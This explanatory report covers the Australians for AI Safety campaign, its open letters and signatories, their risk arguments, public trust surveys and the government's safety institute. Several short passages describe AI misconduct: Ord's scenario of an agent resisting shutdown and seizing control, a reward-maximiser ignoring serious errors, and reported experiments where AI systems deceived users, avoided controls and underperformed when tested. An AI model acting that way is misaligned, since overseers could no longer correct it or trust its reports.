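# Australians for AI Safety: who signed its open letters and what they have said about AI risk

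## The letters, the people who signed them and how the list grew

Australians for AI Safety is a campaign that has pressed the Australian government since July 2023 to take seriously the chance that advanced AI will cause very large harms. It works mainly through open letters addressed to a minister or to whoever will form the next government. The charity Good Ancestors coordinates the campaign, and the charity's chief executive, Greg Sadler, is its spokesperson. By mid-2026 the campaign had produced three open letters and a joint submission to a Senate inquiry. The signatories include the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, professors of computer science and media studies, the head of a company that tests AI models, a member of parliament, and many people with no stated connection to AI.

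Four terms come up throughout this report. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential services. Existential risk is the narrower chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A disaster that killed millions but left survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. An AI Safety Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. It may have no power to punish a company or keep a product off the market, which is why the campaign came to ask for legislation as well.

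### Who organises the campaign

Accounts of how Good Ancestors relates to the campaign differ slightly. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, a page about its work in 2023, Good Ancestors Policy wrote that it had "volunteered its support and expertise" to Australians for AI Safety, as if to a separate body. A note at the foot of Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Good Ancestors as the coordinator. The difference probably matters little in practice, because Sadler was the press contact from the start and the launch notice listed two contacts for supporters, Sadler and the researcher Alexander Saeri, both at Good Ancestors addresses.

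That notice, *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and part of it treats risks to humanity's long-term future as a high priority. According to the notice, organisers from effective altruism and AI safety groups in Australia helped Good Ancestors to coordinate submissions to an open government consultation. The charity ran workshops on writing submissions, which about 50 people had attended by launch day. Roughly three quarters of them were likely to make a submission, and about 70% would probably not have made one otherwise. These figures come from the organisers' own feedback and concern submissions rather than signatures, but they give a fair idea of the network behind the letter when it launched.

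Good Ancestors has since gained some standing with officials. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page for the *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a review of the science of AI risk, lists it among the Australian contributors. The same list includes Harmony Intelligence, a startup whose chief executive, Soroush Pour, has signed two of the campaign's letters.

### July 2023: a letter to Ed Husic

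The first letter went to Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, who was asking the public how Australia should regulate AI. Mulheron (2023), reporting for the radio programme The Wire, dated it to 21 July, five days before Husic's consultation closed. The signatories made four requests:

- recognise the catastrophic and existential risks of AI;
- address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside the known ones;
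- work with other countries on international governance;
- support research into AI safety.

The first of these asks for an acknowledgement rather than new policy. This fit the organisers' complaint, which was that the government's discussion paper on AI risk had left out the largest risks.

The number of signatories is unclear. Australians for AI Safety's press release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, refers to "individuals and organisations representing a cross-section of Australian AI expertise", so organisations could evidently sign too, but it gives no number. It names one signatory, Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at Deakin University. Kyriacos, a community organiser, later posted the text of an email he was sending to politicians, in which he called himself "a signatory of Australians for AI Safety". He wrote it after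 the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and before the 2025 letter, so he most likely meant this letter. He also recalled the group asking for an AI Commission or a similar body, which is not among the four requests in the launch notice.

### 2024: a joint submission to the Senate

In March 2024 the Senate set up a select committee to inquire into the adoption of AI. More than 40 Australian AI experts sent it a joint submission under the campaign's name, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*. The submission was more specific than the broad appeal of 2023 and asked Australia to build an AI safety institute. Australia and other governments had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes" at a summit in Seoul that May, but the experts argued that the country had not positioned itself to learn from, or add to, the work abroad.

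The release names none of the forty-odd as signers. *Appendix 1*, the Parliament of Australia's official index of submissions, lists the document as number 96, under the campaign's name alone. It is easy to confuse with separate submissions from Good Ancestors (number 105), Harmony Intelligence (58), Kyriacos (197) and Michael Kerrison (29), a consultant who had turned to AI governance research. None of those submissions proves that its author also signed number 96.

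Sadler and Pour both gave evidence at the committee's hearing on 16 August 2024. Pocock later cited Sadler's testimony in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*. The charity's own submission, summarised in Good Ancestors Policy's *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, went further than the institute and also asked for safety screening of synthetic DNA at the border. The campaign turned that idea into a separate letter two years later.

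### March to May 2025: an election letter

The second open letter appeared on 24 March 2025, ahead of a federal election, and asked the next government for two things. The first was again an AI Safety Institute. Australians for AI Safety stressed in *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) that Australia was the only Seoul signatory that had yet to set one up. The second request was for an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails, meaning legally binding safety duties for high-risk AI. Husic had consulted on such guardrails, and the signatories wanted the next parliament to legislate them.

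The signatories supported both requests by comparing AI with aviation. They argued that people board aircraft because they trust the framework of rules and testing around them, and that Australians hesitate to use AI because nobody has built an equivalent framework for it. Someone who thinks existential risk is far-fetched could still sign because of this argument.

The campaign paired the letter with an election scorecard, which let voters compare parties and candidates on the two requests. In the 30 April version, full support meant backing a well-funded, independent institute able to test frontier models, and an Act that put guardrails and clear liability on those who develop or deploy high-risk and general-purpose AI. Four parties from quite different parts of the political spectrum backed both: the Australian Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia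 and Trumpet of Patriots. Senator Pocock and other independents did too. The Libertarian Party was generally opposed and called the policies "government schemes". Neither side that could expect to govern made a commitment. The Coalition criticised the Labor government for inaction but took no clear position of its own, and Labor also got a question mark.

The letter had no named addressee until after the election. Husic left the ministry on 12 May, according to the notice on his archived release *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. On 14 May, the campaign delivered the letter to Senator Tim Ayres on his first day as industry minister and sent a copy to the new assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. The government has since responded to both requests to some extent. Ayres (2025) announced an AI Safety Institute that November, and a year later Prime Minister Anthony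 Albanese proposed safety mandates for AI. Academics commented on his proposal in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026).

### May 2026: a letter about synthetic DNA

On 4 May 2026 the campaign wrote to Julie Collins, the Minister for Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, because her department controls what biological material may enter the country. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released the letter's full text and the signatories' names under freedom of information law.

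Australians can order custom-made genetic material from overseas suppliers, and someone with bad intentions could use it to build a pathogen. The signatories' worry was that AI now supplies much of the expertise that such a person would once have lacked. Many large suppliers already check orders for dangerous sequences, but Australian import permits do not require buyers to use a supplier that does. The signatories asked Collins to:

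- make screening by the supplier a condition of every import permit for synthetic genetic material, with a check on the customer's identity and legitimacy wherever an order raises concern;
- put applicants for higher-risk permits first in line for an existing government background check, and publish the criteria for using it;
- review the whole regime with other agencies, including the new AI Safety Institute, and cover domestic production and desktop DNA synthesisers.

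They argued that the permit condition needed no new law. This is the narrowest of the campaign's letters and the only one aimed at a particular route to mass harm.

An unrelated Australian letter appeared the following month. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), dated 13 June, asked the Australian government to lobby the US government to restore access to two of Anthropic's models. It was addressed to Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, and its page showed one signature, from a psychiatry registrar.

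### Why the totals do not form a series

The campaign gave no count in 2023, more than 40 in 2024, "hundreds" in 2025 and "over 125" in 2026. These figures do not support reading the change from 2024 to 2025 as growth from forty experts to several hundred in less than a year.

The 2024 figure counts people whom the campaign described as AI experts. Anyone could sign the 2025 letter until election day, though its organisers particularly wanted people with a connection to Australia and especially valued experts and public figures. When the campaign delivered the letter seven weeks after launch, Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) attributed it to "hundreds of Australian AI experts, public figures, and concerned citizens". That description is accurate, but there is no breakdown of how many signatories were experts. For example, "hundreds"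 could mean 300 signatories, more than seven times the 2024 total. If 40 of them were experts, the number of experts would not have changed since 2024, but if 200 were, it would have grown fivefold.

The wording around the number makes the confusion worse. The same release's headline credits only "AI Experts", and after the opening paragraph it attributes the requests to "the experts". *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, by an outside writer in The Strategist, similarly says that "Australia's AI experts united" in March, although its next sentence notes that the public could sign too.

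The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the 125 names on the 2026 letter. Thirty-five are listed without a job or institution, and others belong to teachers, students, a therapist, a clinical pharmacist and a retired IT project manager. Near the top are biosecurity specialists such as Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who are experts, though not mainly in AI. Some signatories work abroad. The list also includes members of the organising network, with three people from Good Ancestors, four from PauseAI Australia, two from the community group AI Safety Australia & New Zealand and the chief technology officer of Effective Altruism Australia. Thirteen of the 125 names also appear in Parliament's index for 2024, beside submissions those people made individually to the Senate inquiry.

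None of this discredits the letter, whose organiser told Collins plainly that members of the public were among the signers. But "125 experts" would be a poor description of the people who signed it. The same proportions can't be assumed for 2025, when the subject was broader and an election campaign was on. Each document gathered its own signatures rather than adding to a single list, and the latest total is lower than the one before.

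### Confirmed signatories by field

The table lists the better-known people whose signatures are on record. For the 2025 letter, that record includes statements of support that people supplied when they signed. Those who supplied one include Ord, Dazeley, Pour, Sadler, Kyriacos, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney and Paul Salmon, a professor who studies how people and technical systems interact.

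| Field | Signatory | Affiliation when signing | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Richard Dazeley | Deakin University | July 2023, March 2025 |
| Philosophy | Toby Ord | Oxford University | March 2025, May 2026 |
| Psychology | Michael Noetel | University of Queensland | May 2026 |
| Law | Noel Lim | Anika Legal | May 2026 |
| Human factors | Paul Salmon | Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems | March 2025 |
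| Media studies | Terry Flew | University of Sydney | March 2025 |
| Biosecurity | Cassidy Nelson | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | May 2026 |
| Industry | Soroush Pour | Harmony Intelligence | March 2025, May 2026 |
| Policy | Greg Sadler | Good Ancestors | March 2025, May 2026 |
| Policy | Oscar Delaney | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later Macroscopic Ventures | March 2025, May 2026 |
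| Policy | Alexander Saeri | MIT FutureTech | May 2026 |
| Community organising | Yanni Kyriacos | AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, later Technical Alignment Research Accelerator | July 2023 (his own account), March 2025, May 2026 |
| Community organising | Michael Kerrison | AI Safety Australia & New Zealand | May 2026 |
| Parliament | Kate Chaney | Independent member for Curtin | May 2026 |

Law is the least represented field here. Lim runs a legal service and is not an academic. Brendan Walker-Munro, an associate professor at Southern Cross University, also signed in 2026, but the list does not give his discipline. Noetel is better known for survey work than for signing letters. Noetel (2026) used a survey of Australians' attitudes to AI to argue for mandatory testing of frontier systems. The three professors behind the earlier letters, Dazeley, Salmon and Flew, are not on the 2026 list,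 perhaps only because biosecurity is not their subject.

Some people linked to the campaign do not belong in the table, or belong there for one letter only. Peter Vamplew, an information technology professor at Federation University, talked to Mulheron about the dangers of AI on the day the first letter came out, but that item has no mention of a signature. Saeri, Kerrison and Taylor Hawkins of the group Foundations for Tomorrow each supplied a quotation for the scorecard release, but the campaign did not call any of them a signatory at the time. Saeri and Kerrison signed the letter about DNA a year later.

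## Signatories who warn of catastrophic harm

The campaign's letters mostly concern what the government should do. The signatories' reasons for expecting a catastrophe are easier to find in their other publications and statements, which describe three ways it could happen. People could lose control of an AI system that pursues goals they never wanted, someone could misuse a system to attack others, or a system could fail by accident because of how people, software and organisations interact. The signatories give these possibilities different weight, and only Ord gives a numerical estimate of the danger.

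### Toby Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Most of that came from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, which he put at one in ten. He recalled his other estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*: one in 30 for pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

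Ord started from what he took to be the expert community's view, that there was about a one in two chance of someone developing AI agents within the coming century that could outperform humans at almost every task. If such agents account for all of his one in ten, the chance of an existential catastrophe once they exist must be about one in five, because half of one fifth is one tenth. Progress in AI since 2020 bears mainly on whether the agents will arrive. A reader who now considers their arrival certain and keeps the one in five would put the total risk at one in five, twice Ord's figure. Whether one in five is right depends on how hard it is to give such agents goals that are safe for people, and on whether developers manage it in time.

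In the scenario that Ord found most plausible, an AI system seizes control of the future. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to outmanoeuvre their opponents. Such an agent, given a badly chosen goal, might treat people trying to switch it off as opponents too. Ord also described people gradually handing more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary that quotes these passages, leaves open whether his one-in-ten estimate covers these last two scenarios. If it doesn't, his total for AI should be higher.

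By 2024 Ord saw reasons both to lower and to raise his estimate of the risk. Language models, which are not inherently agents, had replaced game-playing agents at the front of the field. They also had plenty of information about human values from the writing they were trained on, so Ord thought the remaining problem was making them care about those values. But some of the world's largest companies had begun to race each other. Ord worried that they understood the dangers less well than the AI labs did, and that they would push for riskier releases and against helpful regulation. Governments had at least started to respond. He called the overall picture mixed and gave no new number, explaining that he had rounded his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved far. Rounding this coarse can hide large changes, since one in five and one in twenty would both round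 to one in ten.

The idea that language models are not agents has since become less reassuring. Good Ancestors' 2025 *Australian AI Policy White Paper* says that the length of tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every seven months. Ord had expected people to build powerful agents out of language models. He suggested that governments could outlaw advanced agents and still benefit from advanced systems that are not agents.

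*Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the book's central claim that this century is unusually dangerous. Ord had anticipated some of this criticism in the book, where he imagined a sceptic who put the risk from AI at one in 100 rather than one in ten. He argued that it doesn't take much evidence to move from one figure to the other, and that either would make AI a key global priority.

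The claim about evidence can be checked by converting the probabilities to odds. One in 100 is 1 to 99 and one in ten is 1 to 9, so evidence that is 11 times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't would move the sceptic to Ord's figure. But the argument also applies to Ord, since equally strong evidence in the other direction would move him down to one in 100. His claim about priorities works better for measures that sacrifice little than for those that sacrifice a lot. A safety institute is easy to justify at one in 100. Halting frontier AI would mean giving up far larger benefits, so a tenfold difference in the risk could decide whether it is justified.

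Ord also explained how AI could raise the risk of an engineered pandemic. Language models make it easier to learn how to engineer and release a pathogen. Very few people want to do this, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. If one person in a million would try, for example, the chance that a group of capable people includes such a person is about 0.1% for a group of 1,000 and nearly 10% for a group of 100,000. The letter about synthetic DNA that Ord signed in 2026 is based on the same worry.

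He thinks lasting safety will take decades of work on international norms, then treaties, and institutions that keep existential risk low. He had earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten, but his statement to the campaign in 2025 was much milder. Australians for AI Safety quoted him as warning that Australia could end up with "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future".

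### Richard Dazeley and the danger of a single goal

In 2023 Dazeley told Australians for AI Safety that it was "simply not safe or ethical" to release increasingly advanced AI before tools and frameworks exist to analyse and monitor it. He wanted labs to be more open, regulation to require openness, and more research into how new models work and what they can do. He gave no probability of catastrophe, but his argument doesn't depend on one, because developers can't justify calling a model safe if they can't tell what it is capable of.

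Openness can reveal a danger, but someone still needs the power to act on it. In the statement with his 2025 signature, Dazeley backed both an AI Act and an institute, so that AI systems would align with society's needs and values. Models that can mislead their testers are also harder to monitor. Michael Kerrison, who signed the 2026 letter, told Australians for AI Safety that seeing advanced models "demonstrate deceptive capabilities" was a wake-up call.

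Dazeley's research with Peter Vamplew of Federation University, who is not a confirmed signatory, bears on how an AI system could go wrong. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Peter Vamplew* lists two papers they wrote with colleagues. The title of the 2018 paper calls human-aligned AI "a multiobjective problem", and the 2021 paper is about low-impact agents, which are meant to do a task with few side effects. In the profile, Vamplew says the danger comes from AI that maximises a reward without constraint. Conventional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, works this way.

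Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to choose a schedule that treats as many patients as possible, and the system finds three plans.

| Plan | Patients treated per day | Serious errors per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 110 | 2 |
| C | 150 | 12 |

The system picks C, because errors don't affect its score. The obvious fix is to subtract points for each error. With a penalty of five points, A scores 95, B scores 100 and C scores 90, so the system now picks B and the hospital is satisfied. Then an upgraded version of the system finds plan D, which treats 400 patients a day with 50 serious errors. D scores 150, so the system picks it. As long as the hospital combines everything into one score, a large enough gain in patients can outweigh any number of errors, and a more capable system is better at finding plans that make this trade-off.

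A multiobjective system counts patients treated and serious errors separately. The hospital could set it to reject every plan with more than two serious errors and then choose the remaining plan that treats the most patients. It would pick plan B no matter how many patients plan D would treat.

The multiobjective approach helps only with harms that someone has thought of and can measure. If plan B also exhausted the nurses and nobody had listed that as an objective, the system would ignore it. Vamplew is also interested in methods for learning human preferences automatically, which might fill some of these gaps. But a system could also learn those preferences wrongly, so the approach reduces the problem of choosing safe goals but doesn't remove it.

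### Paul Salmon and accidents in complex systems

Salmon works in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines and within organisations. Researchers in this field tend to explain an accident by how several ordinary conditions combined, rather than by one broken part or careless person. An AI system could cause such an accident without being misused or having a hostile goal. For instance, a power company might let an AI system balance its grid. The system works well, so the company cuts staff and the remaining operators get little practice. When the system eventually makes a serious mistake, nobody on shift knows how to take over.

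Salmon's research interests include artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. He told Australians for AI Safety that an institute and an AI Act were "urgently required" to manage the risks, and that "we are fast losing the opportunity" to make all AI technologies safe, ethical and beneficial. In that statement he did not say how likely a catastrophe is or how one could happen, so the statement alone is weak evidence that he holds any particular view of catastrophe.

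The 2025 letter's comparison with aviation fits Dazeley's field well, but it has a weakness. Flying became safe partly because investigators could study one crash after another and change the rules each time, and a catastrophic AI failure might not leave that option. The 2024 joint submission, as quoted by Australians for AI Safety, complained that people often learn lessons "only after something goes wrong" and said Australia couldn't risk that with systems that might approach or surpass human abilities. This is a reason to test systems before release, as Dazeley wants, instead of relying on accident reports.

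### Soroush Pour and Oscar Delaney on Australia's part

In August 2024, Pour told the Senate committee that the next generation of AI models "could pose grave risks to public safety", and that if the government did not do the work needed to remove those risks, "the outcomes could be catastrophic". In the remarks that Australians for AI Safety published, he gave no indication of likelihood beyond "could". The same release listed the dangers that his company, Harmony Intelligence, helps AI labs and governments to measure and reduce: election manipulation, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. Most of these are forms of misuse. The company evaluates frontier models and red-teams them, which means deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously.

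Some of what Pour warned about soon happened. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reported that year that their latest models crossed critical thresholds for assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons development. Anthropic had also disclosed that hackers linked to China used its models for espionage. These reports support Pour's expectation about what the next models would be able to do, but they are much weaker evidence about how often people will succeed in using those abilities to kill on a large scale.

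Pour also told the senators that an institute would help to create "a powerful new export industry". His company tests AI models, so he has a commercial interest in that prediction. That interest matters less for his warning about bioterrorism, because Ord shares the warning and does not sell model tests.

The Parliament of Australia index lists five joint answers that Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors sent to senators' further questions after the hearing. One dealt with the funding and structure of a safety institute, and another compared how the Canadian and European AI acts might apply in Australia. The rest covered deepfakes, participation in the workplace and how to engage government on issues that cut across portfolios. In 2025 Pour asked for binding rules as well as an institute. He called AI "as transformative as electricity and as powerful as nuclear technology", and argued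 that nobody would handle either without clear mandatory safeguards.

In his 2025 statement, Delaney called AI safety and security a global challenge. He said "middle powers like Australia" (countries with some diplomatic weight that are not great powers) have an important role in shaping the international discussion and strengthening safety measures. He did not estimate the probability of catastrophe there or describe how one could happen. He focused instead on who can help, which answers the objection that Australia can do little about systems that American or Chinese companies build.

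An outside writer in The Strategist argued that an institute would give Australia a say internationally and make it less dependent on other countries, which might use that dependence as leverage. A comment under the launch notice, *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, predicted in 2023 that Australia would be a sceptical voice in any negotiations on global agreements and standards, and that this would harm the efforts of others. An Australian institute can't order a company in California to change a model, so much of its influence would depend on whether companies let it test their models and whether larger governments use its results.

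### Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri on the safety institute

Noetel and Saeri took up this practical problem when the government announced the institute in November 2025. There is no record of either signing an open letter before then, so at that point they are best described as allies of the campaign.

Noetel thought the institute's leadership was among the most important things to get right. He told Australians for AI Safety that other parts of government already dealt with current AI risks and with encouraging adoption, so the institute needed a leader focused on the safety of frontier AI. He said the leader also needed "credibility in Silicon Valley" and the ability to attract talent and negotiate with companies for access to their systems. Someone whom AI companies trust may be slow to criticise them, but an institute without access to unreleased models couldn't examine them until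 the public was already using them.

Saeri stressed that the institute needed enough money, since staff with the right skills are in demand and probing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. For comparison, the release cited the British institute, which had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Saeri also stressed the need for a clear mission statement. He accepted that all of AI's challenges deserve attention, but he thought the institute had to concentrate on risks that could do severe or catastrophic damage. Without such a rule, a small agency could easily spend all its time on existing products, because people complain about those every week and not about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

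Neither researcher gave his own estimate of the danger in these comments. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that most Australians wanted preventing AI catastrophe to be a priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This finding about public opinion doesn't show how likely Noetel or Saeri think a catastrophe is.

### Disagreements about probability and about halting development

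Most of these people give no number, so they may disagree far more than their shared requests suggest. People who put the risk at 1% and at 30% could both sign a letter asking for a safety institute. Hunter Jay, an Australian entrepreneur who is not a confirmed signatory, gave a high estimate. He told the news site Capital Brief, in *'Everyone dies, or worse'*, that there was a 20–30% chance of things going "quite badly", by which he meant that everyone dies or worse. Ord's estimate of one in ten is lower, even though it also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects.

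"Catastrophic" can also refer to harms of very different sizes. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* says that an expert assessment of AI threats to Australia applied the label to anything that would kill more than 1,000 Australians a year or cost over $20 billion. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* reported that the experts thought it 40–50% likely that AI would cause at least "moderate" harm, meaning more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs, within five years by giving people dangerous capabilities. That probability is four or five times Ord's, but the harm could be millions of times smaller.

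The signatories also differ over whether anyone should stop building more powerful systems. InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* listed Dazeley and Vamplew among the Australians who signed an international letter in 2023. The letter called on labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs refused. A few months later Dazeley signed the first Australians for AI Safety letter, whose four requests did not include a pause. Signatories can therefore support the campaign's more modest requests and still want a halt, as the four people from PauseAI Australia who signed the 2026 letter presumably do.

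Pour and Noetel seem to assume that frontier development will continue, since an export industry in testing needs new models to test, and a director who negotiates for access needs companies that are still building them. Ord's idea of outlawing advanced agents falls somewhere in between. Good Ancestors has gone further than the letters it coordinates. Its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* suggests that a global treaty could cap AI capability to prevent systems that dramatically exceed human cognitive abilities, although it lists this among the tasks for 2026 and beyond, after the institute and the Act.

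In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter, released an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not another temporary pause. InnovationAus' *Australians Join Global Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Australian AI safety activists and academics were among the first 800 or so signatories. A month later, Australians for AI Safety put the total at over 126,000.

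It is unconfirmed whether Ord, Dazeley, Salmon, Vamplew, Pour, Delaney, Noetel and Saeri signed that statement. Their support for a safety institute doesn't show whether they favour a ban on superintelligence, because an institute could be useful with or without one. It could help establish whether superintelligence was safe enough to lift a ban, and if there were no ban, its tests might be the main check on systems that companies were going to build anyway.

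## Arguments from trust and present harms, and the government's response

Some signatories argue for regulation without relying on any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. They reason that Australians who distrust AI will hold back from using it, and the country will then lose much of the benefit. This argument is easier to put to an industry minister than Ord's one-in-ten estimate of catastrophe, because the government already wants people to use AI.

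### Does regulation lead people to use AI?

When Australians for AI Safety delivered the 2025 letter, it published a comment from Terry Flew, a media studies professor and signatory: "If people do not trust AI, they will be reluctant to use it."

The letter, which the community organiser Yanni Kyriacos also signed, goes further than Flew's remark. It uses a comparison with aviation to call for assurance, meaning checks that give people a good reason to trust AI, and wider use is supposed to follow. Advertising could also raise trust, but without making any product safer.

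The campaign's evidence was a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They sampled between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country and matched each sample to the adult population by age, gender and region where they could. The campaign's summary doesn't quite match the published Australian results.

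| Campaign's claim about Australians | Closest result in the study |
|---|---|
| One-third trust AI | 36% are willing to trust a range of AI applications |
| 78% demand stronger government regulation | 77% agree that regulation is necessary; 78% are concerned about negative outcomes |
| Half have experienced or witnessed harm | 37%, on average, have experienced or observed the negative outcomes listed |

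The second claim's figure is close to the survey's, but its wording is stronger. Respondents rated their agreement that regulation of AI, or of a specific application of it, "is needed", and the researchers counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. Still, only 30% of Australians thought current safeguards were adequate, so the campaign was broadly right about public opinion.

The third claim looks exaggerated but may not be, because the 37% is an average across different outcomes. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's two-page Australian summary, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives 58% for the most common outcome, a loss of human interaction and connection. At least 58% must therefore have encountered at least one of the outcomes, though not everyone would call that loss a harm.

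The campaign's statement that the study "shows people won't use AI if they don't trust it" is a bigger problem. Half of Australians use AI regularly and only 36% are willing to trust it, so a fair number of people must use it without trusting it. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, even though trust fell in most of those countries. Australia was among the four where workplace use grew most. Flew's own wording is safer, since reluctant people may still use AI, but less often or for less important things.

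The study gives some support to the link with regulation. People who considered regulation adequate were more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to use it (0.45). Views about regulation therefore account for at most roughly a fifth of the variation in use (0.45 squared is about 0.2). The share may be smaller because the influence could also run the other way. People who enjoy using AI may assume that the laws are fine, and 90% of Australians knew of no law or policy on AI.

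In Germany, the share of people who thought regulation was adequate fell from 41% to 31% between 2022 and 2024, even though the European Union adopted its AI Act in that time. This is a weak test because most of the Act's duties had yet to take effect, but passing a law evidently doesn't reassure people by itself. Across all countries, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use. Only 74% said the same about assurance by an independent third party, which was the lowest figure of the eight options and the closest option to what a safety institute does. Survey answers about hypothetical behaviour are also a poor guide to what people actually do.

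The study therefore shows that regulation would be popular, and makes it plausible that good regulation would raise trust. It doesn't show that regulation would speed up adoption. Showing that would require following the same people before and after new rules came in.

### The criticism that extinction warnings distract

Other critics of AI also worry about harm but think extinction is the wrong thing to focus on. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tim Miller, then co-director of the University of Melbourne's Centre of AI and Digital Ethics, told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that treating AI on that level was "ridiculous". He was responding to the global statement, not to the first Australian letter, which appeared in July,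 so his criticism applies to the letter only where it makes the same claim.

Miller pointed out that pandemics have happened and that several countries have nuclear weapons ready to use. He thought the idea of an AI forming its own goals and deciding to destroy humanity was speculative, and that the most powerful AI of the time only predicted sequences of words. He said existing systems were already harming people, disproportionately those who were poor or not white. He also suspected a commercial motive, because a company that warns its product might outsmart everyone also advertises how clever the product is.

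Information Age illustrated the point about existing harms with Robodebt, an illegal government program that harmed welfare recipients on a large scale. Robodebt used a simple algorithm, and the damage came from taking people out of the decisions, so no test of frontier AI would have caught it. The magazine also cited a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two computational linguists, who warned that language models could entrench bias and spread misinformation.

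The criticism is most persuasive when it is about limited resources. A parliament passes only so many laws a year, and people on welfare have less influence than technology executives over which ones it passes. If ministers spend their time on a disaster that may never come, the next Robodebt could get less scrutiny.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University who had signed the global statement, replied that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that nobody regulated AI. He wanted governments to monitor models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking computers, deceiving users and making complex plans. Three years later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but hacking was the first capability Goldstein listed, and the incident makes Miller's point about word prediction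 much less reassuring. Miller's points about who gets hurt and who profits from hype don't depend on how capable the models are.

The signatories' own reply is that the 2023 letter asked the government to address catastrophic risks *alongside* known ones. This answers the charge that they would ignore present harms, but it leaves open who pays for both. The government kept working on present harms after the letter. In August 2024 it changed the criminal law to make clear that offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover AI-made images, and it promised a "digital duty of care" that would make technology companies responsible for preventing online harms. There is no sign that the warnings about extinction stopped this work, though the government might have moved faster without them.

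Miller was talking about the models of 2023, so his remarks don't show what he thinks now. In 2026, researchers who focus on existing harms emphasised doing more about several problems at once. A July article from ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making, described the government's newest AI plans as a good starting point and called for much more work on misinformation, deepfakes, unsafe health apps and public security.

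Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney and a chief investigator at that centre, went further in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). Weatherall began with harms that Australians already face, including "nudify" apps, voice-cloning scams and chatbots that have isolated teenagers, but also treated frontier risks as serious. Weatherall noted that nobody can fully predict how AI will act, and that in experiments AI systems have deceived users, avoided controls and underperformed when they detected a test.

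Weatherall did not mention extinction, and the article proposed two next steps, a digital duty of care and better digital access for all Australians. So a scholar can take loss of control seriously without accepting Ord's estimate or giving present harms lower priority. Weatherall was a special guest at the campaign's 2025 election town hall, according to its announcement, *Australia's AI Crossroads*, but that does not make Weatherall a signatory.

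### The government's position from 2024 to 2026

Ed Husic, the minister who received the first letter, promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that Australia would create a safety institute. That September the government published a voluntary safety standard, and its consultation on mandatory guardrails closed in early October. In November, Pocock, the independent senator, recommended that the government introduce legislation for the guardrails in the next sitting period and fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. The government did neither before the election.

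Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced the institute on 25 November 2025. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of assessing AI capabilities and advising where the law might need updating, but stressed that Australia already had "strong, adaptive laws".

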